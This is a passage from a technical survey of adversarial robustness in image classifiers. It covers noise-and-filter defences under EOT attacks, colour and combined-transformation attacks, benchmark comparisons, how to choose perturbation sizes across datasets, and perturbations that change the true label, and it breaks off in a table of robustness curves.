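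*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough evaluation. The preprocessing adds random noise to each CIFAR-10 image and then smooths it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so preserves edges. The network includes both steps as a layer during training and testing, so an attack on the network has to pass through them.

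Because of the noise, each run gives a slightly different gradient, and a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail on the next. The standard solution, which Athalye and colleagues also used, is expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the attack averages the gradient over several random draws to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

Stalder and colleagues ran both standard AutoAttack and AutoAttack with EOT. The table gives robust accuracies in percent, and all the networks in it were adversarially trained.

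| Network | No preprocessing, standard AutoAttack | Noise and filters, standard AutoAttack | Noise and filters, AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WRN-28-10, short training | 61.60 | 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10, long training | 64.40 | 73.08 | 70.90 |

In the second row, 5 of the 7 points that the preprocessing seemed to add disappear once the attack accounts for the noise. In the third row, most of the gain remains. The researchers also wrote a BPDA-based attack against their own filter. This attack computes the perturbation on filtered images without noise. The preprocessing still helped, but its large advantage at high values of ε disappeared, and the researchers suspect that the filter had been hiding useful gradients.

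Their largest network reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the previous best of 73.71%. With EOT, its accuracy was 73.00%, below the previous best.

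## Testing a trained model on recoloured and otherwise altered images

A deployed classifier also receives images that differ from its training images because of a new camera, different lighting or an attacker who recolours them. In the tests in this section, the model stays fixed and only the test images change. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on who chooses the change and how large it is allowed to be.

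### Three measurements

Let $f$ be the trained model and $T_s$ a transformation with setting $s$, such as a hue shift of $s$ degrees. Accuracy on transformed images uses the same setting for every image:

$$A_s(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Worst-case accuracy over a family of transformations lets an attacker choose a different setting for each image from an allowed set $S$:

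$$W_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{s\in S}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Robust accuracy on transformed images fixes the setting again, but adds a small perturbation to each altered image:

$$R_{s,\varepsilon}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

$R_{s,\varepsilon}$ can't exceed $A_s$, and neither can $W_S$ for any $s$ in $S$, but both can be far lower. Suppose a model misclassifies each image at exactly one of ten hue settings, and a tenth of the images are misclassified at each setting. Its accuracy is 90% at every setting, but its worst-case accuracy over the ten settings is zero.

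*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets, measuring both worst-case robustness and average robustness to random perturbations, which it calls probabilistic robustness. Adversarial training usually improved both more than methods designed for the average did. The random perturbations were small pixel noise, so the result may not carry over to colour changes.

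### How to describe a colour change

Image files usually store red, green and blue values. Colour attacks often convert these to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful the pixel is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue values). The experiments on dataset variants use "saturation" for an unrelated contrast curve.

A dull red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has a saturation of 0.5 and a value of 0.8. Shifting its hue by a third of the colour wheel turns it into (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), a dull green. This changes two of its three RGB values by 0.4, or 102 brightness steps, nearly thirteen times the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. A grey pixel has no saturation, so the same shift leaves it unchanged.

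Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, used five changes, with the same limits on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet:

| Change | What it does | Allowed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Adds $s$ to every pixel's hue | −π to π, the whole wheel |
| Saturation | Multiplies every pixel's saturation by $s$ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds $s$ to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
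| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by $s$ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the picture by $s$ degrees | −10 to 10 |

The name of an alteration doesn't specify the exact operation. Reducing contrast could mean multiplying pixel values by 0.7, which darkens the whole image. Ding and colleagues instead pulled values towards mid-grey, which brightens the dark parts. Two laboratories could therefore both report "contrast 0.7" but test on different images.

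Gamma mapping, the brightness curve $x^\gamma$, also has only one setting, γ. Testers can use it to test a fixed model or to retrain one. Any γ between about 0.77 and 1.3 keeps every pixel value within 0.1 of the original.

### Searching for the worst setting

For a single setting such as hue, a tester can try the whole range at small intervals. Trying every combination of several settings quickly takes a lot of computation, since ten values for each of five settings make 100,000 versions of every picture.

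The attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) instead tries up to 1,000 random combinations of hue and saturation shifts and stops at the first one that changes the model's prediction. The hue shift can take any value, while the saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each draw, so the attack tends to find less garish images first. Random search can miss rare failures: if 0.1% of settings fool the model, 1,000 uniformly random draws miss all of them about 37% of the time.

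Hsiung and colleagues used a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the setting:

$$s^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_S\big(s^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L(f(T_{s^t}(x)), y))\big)$$

The attack combines several changes by applying them one after another, and it also searches for the most damaging order. In tests, it outperformed a grid search and used less computation. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

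Gradient search may understate how vulnerable a model is to hue shifts. Ten gradient steps over the whole colour wheel overturned 14.4% of an ordinary ResNet50's correct predictions on CIFAR-10. Hosseini and Poovendran fooled a different network, VGG16, on more than 14% of images with just one random hue shift per image. ResNet50 may resist recolouring better, but hue is also hard for gradient methods to search because its formula changes abruptly between colours. Trying a few hundred hues per image would show whether the gradient search missed hues that fool ResNet50.

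### What the attacks found

Trying up to 1,000 random recolourings per image lowered VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4% (the paper's introduction gives 8.6%). A VGG16 trained on both the original images and randomly recoloured ones kept an accuracy of 69.1%. Much of the weakness therefore came from a lack of recoloured images in training.

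*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which applies one function to the colour of every pixel. Pixels of the same colour all change to the same new colour, but reds and greens can shift in different directions. The attack optimises the function's values at a grid of colours and interpolates for the colours in between.

The red-green-blue version allows each value to change by at most 0.1. The main version works in CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people, and allows each rescaled coordinate to change by at most 0.06. A penalty encourages similar colours to move together but sets no firm limit, so an exact repetition needs the same penalty weight and optimiser as well as the same bounds.

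The table gives Laidlaw and Feizi's accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Pixel attack" means an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | Pixel attack | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Against the pixel attack | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary, greyscale input | 88.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

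TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. Converting images to greyscale before classification didn't help, because the attack can still change how light each colour is.

Combining attacks lowers accuracy further because together they can produce pictures that neither can produce alone. Suppose an attacker may scale the brightness of a whole picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. The first step can lower a pixel from 0.80 to 0.72, and the second can lower it to 0.69 while raising a neighbouring pixel.

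Hsiung and colleagues took this furthest. Their generalised adversarial training starts from a network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks and continues on combinations of all the changes. These are their results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Clean | Hue | Brightness | Contrast | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Five changes combined | Five changes and ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
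| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Generalised | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Generalised training gained 45 points against the combined changes and lost 7 against AutoAttack, compared with ℓ∞ training.

### Why the studies disagree about adversarial training

Compared with ordinary training, training against small pixel changes helped slightly in Hosseini and Poovendran's test and a great deal in Laidlaw and Feizi's, but it halved accuracy under Hsiung and colleagues' combined changes. These experiments used different networks, search methods and limits on the changes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

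The size of the colour change probably explains much of the disagreement. The red-green-blue version of ReColorAdv can change an image by at most 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance, about three times the ε used in training, and the network trained on pixel attacks kept 74.9% accuracy against it. However, a free hue shift can move a pixel value across the whole range, and a brightness shift of 0.2 moves it by 51 steps, so there is little reason to expect ℓ∞ training to protect against either.

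That doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training made the network more vulnerable. The brightness attack lowered the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by 3 points and the ℓ∞-trained one's by 10. A network trained to ignore small differences between pixels may have less information to use in a dimmed picture, where more of the differences are small. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives another possible reason, which applies when an incidental feature of the training data, such as a background, usually accompanies a class. It shows that adversarial perturbations can then raise or lower accuracy on data without that link, depending on how strong the link is and how easily the features separate the classes.

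The effect of the hue attack also depends on the dataset. It lowered an ordinary WideResNet-34's accuracy by 18.2 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1 on SVHN, where house numbers come in many colours and colour is little help in identifying the digit. This fits the finding of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to distinguish classes.

### Checking that the label survives

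A worst-case search looks for images that the model gets wrong. The transformation may have changed the true class of some of them, in which case the model's "error" may be the right answer.

Hosseini and Poovendran argued that people name objects by shape more than by colour, but supported this with example pictures rather than a test with human participants. If the original class was no longer recognisable in 10% of the pictures that newly fooled VGG16, removing those pictures would raise its accuracy from 5.7% to at most 14.5%. The model would still look fragile, but the result of a comparison between two models could change if their accuracies were only a few points apart.

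The direct check is to have people label a random sample of the altered pictures. The sample should come from those that fooled the model, because randomly transformed pictures will contain fewer doubtful cases. People should also label the originals, mixed in with the altered pictures, since they make mistakes on tiny photographs even without alterations. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, recruits participants online and screens them for fluent English and colour blindness. If people recognise 95% of 400 altered pictures, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way.

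Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS as an automatic substitute for human judgements of similarity, with which it agrees fairly well. It compares two pictures by a neural network's responses to them. However, LPIPS measures how visible a change is, and a visible change, such as turning a red car blue, can leave the object's category the same.

Limiting the strength of each change helps keep objects visible, provided the tester also tests the changes in combination. Multiplying pixel values by 1.3 turns everything above 0.77 pure white. Adding 0.2 first lowers that threshold to 0.57, so a pale object on a pale background could vanish even if each change alone would leave it visible. Removing all saturation can also make a red digit vanish against a green wall if both have the same HSV value.

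Recolouring an image can make its label doubtful when colour helps define the class. ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a modest hue shift gives a lemon the colour of an orange. It also has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green. Hsiung and colleagues allowed every hue on ImageNet, so doubtful labels may account for part of the fall in accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9% under their hue attack. The same problem applies to ripe and unripe fruit or stained tissue samples. Evaluators can reduce it by restricting the hue range for each class or by protecting parts of the picture, as the ColorFool attack does. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), ColorFool treats sky, water, plants and people as regions where viewers are sensitive to colour.

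A rough test of how much a dataset depends on colour is to train a network on greyscale copies. Laidlaw and Feizi's ordinary network reached 88.3% on greyscale CIFAR-10 and 92.2% in colour, so shape and shading are enough for most of those images. (Small pixel perturbations can change the true label as well, which affects the choice of ε.)

### Small perturbations on altered images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured robust accuracy on altered images at a much larger scale, testing 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The altered test sets included 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths, as well as newly collected photographs and drawings of the same classes. They attacked the altered images at the usual ε. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they used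 a faster attack that gives similar results.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. For the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models, the drop was 32 points under low contrast and 30 under fog. The table gives results for individual CIFAR-10 models in percent, and its altered columns are averages over all the changes.

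| Model | Clean, original | Clean, altered | Robust, original | Robust, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, the most robust on the originals | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 |
| FBF, an early fast method | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |
| Generalised training (Hsiung and colleagues) | 82.1 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 24.8 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Some of the loss comes from ordinary errors on harder images, but the models also become easier to attack. Of the images that BDM classifies correctly before the attack, the attack makes it misclassify about 24% on the original test set and 42% on the altered ones.

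Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more robustness under these changes. This is true when the loss is measured in points, since BDM, the more robust model, loses 26 and FBF loses 18. But BDM keeps 63% of its original robustness and FBF keeps 58%, so BDM's robustness carries over no worse than FBF's.

CARD-Deck led Croce and colleagues' ranking for common corruptions. It has the table's best accuracy on altered images but almost no robustness to small perturbations on any images, so high accuracy on altered images is not evidence of high robust accuracy on them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, a 2026 study, measures average accuracy under corruptions and accuracy under AutoAttack in separate experiments.

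### What a ranking on the original images predicts

On most of the altered datasets, a model's robust accuracy is approximately a linear function of its robust accuracy on the original images. A linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation between models ($R^2 > 0.9$). A model with robust accuracy 20 points higher than another's on the original test set will therefore usually be more robust on altered images too, for example blurred ones, if the attacker's ε stays the same.

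The prediction is weaker for noise, fog and low contrast, and weaker still when poor models are left out of the comparison. Rankings are therefore least reliable among the leading models, where people use them most often. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It fell from 22nd place to 57th in the overall ranking, which also counts unfamiliar attacks.

Robustness to other kinds of attack is harder to predict. ℓ∞ robustness on the original images correlated well with robustness to ReColorAdv, as expected, since that attack makes small colour changes. It had almost no correlation with robustness to StAdv, which slightly shifts and bends parts of the picture.

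Larger colour changes can reverse a ranking. *CARBEN* (2022), a public ranking based on Hsiung and colleagues' attacks, lists two ResNet50 models for ImageNet. The model with ℓ∞ training scores higher than the other under AutoAttack (28.94% against 20.94%) but lower under the combined colour changes and rotation (8.95% against 36.21%).

Hsiung and colleagues also compared the top ten CIFAR-10 models in the ranking by Croce and colleagues. The models' order under AutoAttack had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with their order under Hsiung and colleagues' own attacks, where 1 would mean the same order. They take this as a sign that ℓ∞ rankings are incomplete. But with ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the rankings under two versions of their own attack had a correlation of only 0.16. The reversal between the two ImageNet models is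 clearer evidence for their claim.

A model trained on recoloured images still needs testing on other changes. Hsiung and colleagues' generalised network did well against colour attacks, but its robust accuracy on Li and colleagues' altered images was only 0.1 points above the straight line's prediction from its score on the originals.

Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models made the same prediction on attacked images. Agreement on the original test set closely predicted agreement on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set ($R^2$ of 0.99) and on images altered with one kind of noise ($R^2$ of 0.95). Earlier work had used such agreement to estimate clean accuracy without labels, and these results suggest that it can also estimate robust accuracy without them, at least for changes like these two.

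## Choosing perturbation sizes for different datasets

Li and colleagues could attack blurred and original photographs at the same ε because both sets had the same classes and format. The usual ℓ∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and it isn't clear what "the same ε" would mean for these two datasets.

Perturbation sizes can be matched almost exactly when one dataset is a rescaled copy of the other, as with Pan and Zufelt's half-contrast copies. Digits aren't rescaled photographs, so matching sizes between these two datasets has to use a measurable property that both have. The candidates are the distance between classes, the image size, and the point at which people start to see a different class.

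### The distance between classes

The class separation of a dataset is the smallest distance between any two of its images from different classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measures it in the ℓ∞ norm on the training images of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The critical value for ε is half the separation, which can be proved in a few lines.

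Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that ε is smaller than $r$. Let the classifier give every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. An attacker moves an image $x$ to $x+\delta$, which is at most ε away from $x$. For any image $z$ of another class, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x+\delta-z\| \;\ge\; \|x-z\|-\|\delta\| \;\ge\; 2r-\varepsilon \;>\; \varepsilon$$

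The attacked image is therefore still closer to $x$ than to any image of another class, and the classifier labels it correctly. This holds for every image in the dataset and every allowed δ, so clean and robust accuracy on those images are both 100%.

Now let ε be $r$ or more, and let $x$ and $z$ be a pair from different classes exactly $2r$ apart. Their midpoint $(x+z)/2$ is a valid image, and the attacker can reach it from either side. Any classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it fails on $x$ or on $z$. Perfect robust accuracy on a fixed set of images is thus possible only when ε is below half the class separation. (The theorem of Yang and colleagues also includes ε equal to half the separation, but the midpoint rules that case out.)

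The table compares this limit with the values of ε in use. The robust accuracies are for adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues reported the first, and Yang and colleagues obtained the others with 10 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Class separation | Half of it | ε | ε as a share of the half | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% | 89.3% |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 27% | 97.2% |
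| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 8/255 | 67% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 8/255 | 30% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 6% | 82.3% |

All these values of ε are below the limit, so the distances between the images don't rule out a perfect classifier on any of the four training sets. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data.

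However, the share does not work as a rule for matching the difficulty of datasets. MNIST at ε = 0.3 has the largest share in the table but the second-highest robust accuracy. SVHN is also easier to defend than CIFAR-10, although the attacker uses more than twice the share. The most direct comparison is between MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the shares are almost equal but the robust accuracies differ by nearly 54 points. Matching the 81% share of MNIST at ε = 0.3 would require raising ε on CIFAR-10 to about 22/255, which would widen the gap further.

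### What the separation leaves out

The classifier in the proof is given every image's label in advance, whereas a trained network has to label new images. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from any training image of another class. But a test image's nearest training image may still belong to another class, in which case the proof's classifier mislabels it even without an attack.

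In another experiment, they trained their networks on the test images as well as the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.98% on MNIST at 0.1, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, so networks of standard design can represent a nearly perfect robust classifier for these images. With normal adversarial training, robust accuracy was lower on test images than on training images by 2.7 points for MNIST, 25.7 for SVHN and 49.9 for CIFAR-10. Most of the difference in difficulty between the datasets comes from generalizing robustness to new images, which the separation doesn't measure. Ding and colleagues' contrast experiment on MNIST had already shown that the average ℓ2 distance between classes can't account for robust accuracy either.

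The separation also depends on a single pair of images. If ε rises just above half the separation, a classifier is only certain to fail on one image of that pair, perhaps out of 50,000 images. The pair may also be a labelling mistake. SVHN contains the same picture twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another of its closest pairs includes a plainly mislabelled digit. Yang and colleagues obtained a separation of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 training examples. With the duplicate left in, the separation is zero, and the rule would allow no perturbation.

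### Why published separations differ

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) also measured distances between classes in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* and found larger values, 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 images from each dataset, whereas Yang and colleagues used the full training sets. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but can't increase it, because the existing pairs remain.

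The size of the effect may depend on the number of pairs compared. Ten thousand images form about 50 million pairs, and the 60,000 training images of MNIST form about 1.8 billion. Yang and colleagues compared MNIST's test images with its training images, which makes 600 million pairs, and got an in-between value of 0.812. CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern, with 0.27 for the sample, 0.220 between test and training images, and 0.212 within the training set. An ε tied to the separation would therefore shrink as more images were collected, even if the task and the attacker stayed the same.

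Risse and colleagues state that any classifier on CIFAR-10 must trade accuracy against robustness once ε reaches 0.25, because an attacker can then turn an image of one class into an image of another. That threshold is the full distance between the classes. By the midpoint argument, the conflict begins at half that distance, because an attacker can perturb either image into the one midway between them. The threshold should be about 0.135 on their sample, and it is 0.106 on the full training set.

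Their distances are still useful for datasets that Yang and colleagues didn't measure. For GTSRB, the German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, so ε = 8/255 is about 90% of half that distance. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network nevertheless reached 74.34% robust accuracy on traffic signs at that ε, compared with 45.50% on CIFAR-10. They had removed dark images, which may have widened the separation. For Fashion-MNIST, the smallest distance is 0.36, and half of that is 0.18. Perfect robust accuracy on all these images is therefore impossible at ε = 0.3, which Ding and colleagues seem to have used for their clothing pictures. Nobody has reported how many images this affects, so it's unclear whether it explains much of the 65.3% they measured.

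The choice of norm can change which dataset has the more widely separated classes. In the samples of Risse and colleagues, the classes of MNIST are more than three times as far apart as those of CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the smallest distance between classes is 3.03 for MNIST and 3.61 for CIFAR-10. A tester who scaled ε to class separation would therefore allow much larger perturbations on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, but slightly smaller ones in ℓ2.

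Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, do use half the separation as a test setting, but for random noise and for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. Their score is the relative change in accuracy after uniform noise of up to ε:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with noise} - \text{clean accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

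If noise is limited to half the separation between classes, it can't make images of different classes overlap, so any loss of accuracy can be described as avoidable in principle. For CIFAR-10 this rule gives a limit of 27/255, which is reasonable for noise because noise rarely points in a harmful direction. For an attacker, the same limit would be more than three times the usual one.

### Picture size and the ℓ2 norm

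MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures also differ in size, and in the ℓ2 norm size matters even when nothing else changes. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. Every difference between two pictures $x$ and $z$ then occurs $b^2$ times:

$$\|x_b - z_b\|_2 = \sqrt{b^2\sum_i (x_i-z_i)^2} = b\,\|x-z\|_2$$

Doubling the width and height therefore doubles all ℓ2 distances. As in the earlier example of resizing, ℓ∞ distances stay the same.

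Shafahi and colleagues proved that the limits of robustness scale in the same way. If an attacker with limit ε can defeat every possible classifier on a given share of the small pictures, an attacker with limit $b\varepsilon$ can do so on the enlarged ones, and vice versa. The first direction holds because an attack on a small picture can be enlarged along with it. For the converse, any classifier for small pictures can be used on large ones by first averaging each block. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least $b$, so an attack of length $b\varepsilon$ on the large picture becomes one of length at most ε on the small one.

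"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" tests this on MNIST digits at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. With adversarial training, the ε at which the networks failed roughly doubled each time the side doubled, as the paper's theorem implies for the best classifier. Ordinarily trained networks were instead easier to fool on the larger digits. Ordinary training was at fault, because the images contained the same information at every size.

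Shafahi and colleagues next compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 at nearly the same image size. MNIST digits at 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, slightly more than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. At equal ℓ2 limits, the CIFAR-10 networks were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of pixel values can't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to the greater complexity of photographs, meaning that each class spreads over more of the space of possible images. They inferred this from the results and didn't measure the spread.

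The customary ℓ2 limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are roughly proportional to image width. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and ImageNet networks usually receive images seven times as wide, at 224 pixels. Multiplying the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 by seven gives 3.5, close to the ImageNet limit of 3.

### Real photographs at higher resolution

A photograph taken at higher resolution has finer detail than an enlarged copy of a smaller one. In their June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, rather than enlarging small ones as Shafahi and colleagues had. Besides the vegetable seeds, they used photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30) and artificial pictures (ResynthDB), for which the task is to identify the image generator that made each one. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, using four architectures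 and four kinds of training or defence.

For each network, they searched for the smallest change that would fool it on each correctly classified image, then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. The table shows the most robust network at each size. Each ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values.

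| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels (millionths) | Mean squared change, 400 pixels (millionths) | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels | Growth in ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43.2 | 2.86 | 4.55 | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 315 | 56.6 | 1.97 | 5.21 | 2.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.28 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.3 times |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that adversarial examples become easier to make as pictures get larger. This is true when the change is measured by its average per pixel value, which falls by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. The ℓ2 length of the required change instead grows with picture size, though by far less than the factor of 6.25 expected from enlargement alone. Using the same ℓ2 limit at both sizes would therefore make the larger pictures look easier to defend, while scaling the limit with picture width would make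 them look harder to defend.

The most robust type of network sometimes changed with perturbation size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The comparison is clearest on Food-30, where an adversarially trained ResNet50 was the most robust at all four sizes.

The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from geometry, from the pictures or from the networks. The networks seem to be responsible for at least part of it, based on the block-averaging argument. A classifier for Food-30 pictures at 256 pixels could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to the network trained at 64 pixels. Fooling it on 90% of the images it classifies correctly would take an ℓ2 length of about 7.9, four times the 1.97 in the table, if the attacks at 64 pixels found close to the smallest possible changes. A length of about 4.1 was enough for the network trained directly at 256 pixels. The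 block-averaging classifier would probably be less accurate on clean pictures, since networks for small pictures typically were.

### Perturbations that change the true label

Every value of ε so far rests on the assumption that the correct label stays the same within the limit. If ε is too large, an attacker can turn an image of a 3 into a 5 without exceeding it. A model that still answers 3 is then wrong, but its answer counts as correct when robust accuracy is measured.

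In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to make such pictures from MNIST digits. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing for a small rotation or shift, and used that training digit to guide the change. The program made 100 altered digits at each of the ℓ∞ limits 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, with an image editor that enforced the limit.

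Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| ℓ∞ limit | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% changed label | 26% changed label |
| 0.4 | 37% changed label | 88% changed label |

All the evaluators agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

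A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would change its answer whenever they did, and robust accuracy would count each change as an error. The results above imply that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 would be at most 79% on the digits altered by the program and 74% on those altered by hand. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 89.3% at the same limit. Even allowing for the small samples, that is probably more than such a classifier could score, so some of the model's robustness consists of keeping the same answer when it should change.

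A certificate doesn't help, even when its proof is mathematically correct, because it also assumes that the original label is right for every image within the limit, including images that no longer show the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The model gave the original label for 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered at that limit, but it agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with the evaluators on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

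More robust models tended to do worse on these pictures. Of the altered digits whose label had changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it for none. These percentages come from only 21 pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. The drop was already present in networks trained at limits below 0.1.

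The evidence is more limited for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work showing that changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. The usual perturbation size of 8/255 is about a third of the smaller value. For ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

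Human judgement gives a tighter limit than class separation. Half the separation is 0.369 for MNIST and 27/255 for CIFAR-10, and in both cases a smaller change was enough to mislead people. This is because class separation is measured only between images in the dataset, while an attacker can create a convincing 5 that isn't in it. Setting limits by human judgement doesn't make the datasets equally difficult either. By this standard, the perturbation allowed on MNIST is already too large and the one allowed on CIFAR-10 could be larger, yet robust accuracy is higher on MNIST.

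No ℓp limit can completely separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19, although random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier that is robust to every change of that size has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. The researchers also prove that a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

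### Robustness curves and reversed rankings

Since no rule determines a single correct ε, it is safer to report a robustness curve, which shows the share of misclassified images at every ε. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and never falls, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does.

Attacks miss some errors, so a measured curve may underestimate the error rate but not overestimate it. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image, so they produce the whole curve at once.

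Risse and colleagues drew such curves for small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. These are the shares of test images misclassified under attack at three ℓ∞ limits:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| With a provable bound (Wong and Kolter's method) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial, with a penalty for small margins | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
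| With a penalty for small margins in several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

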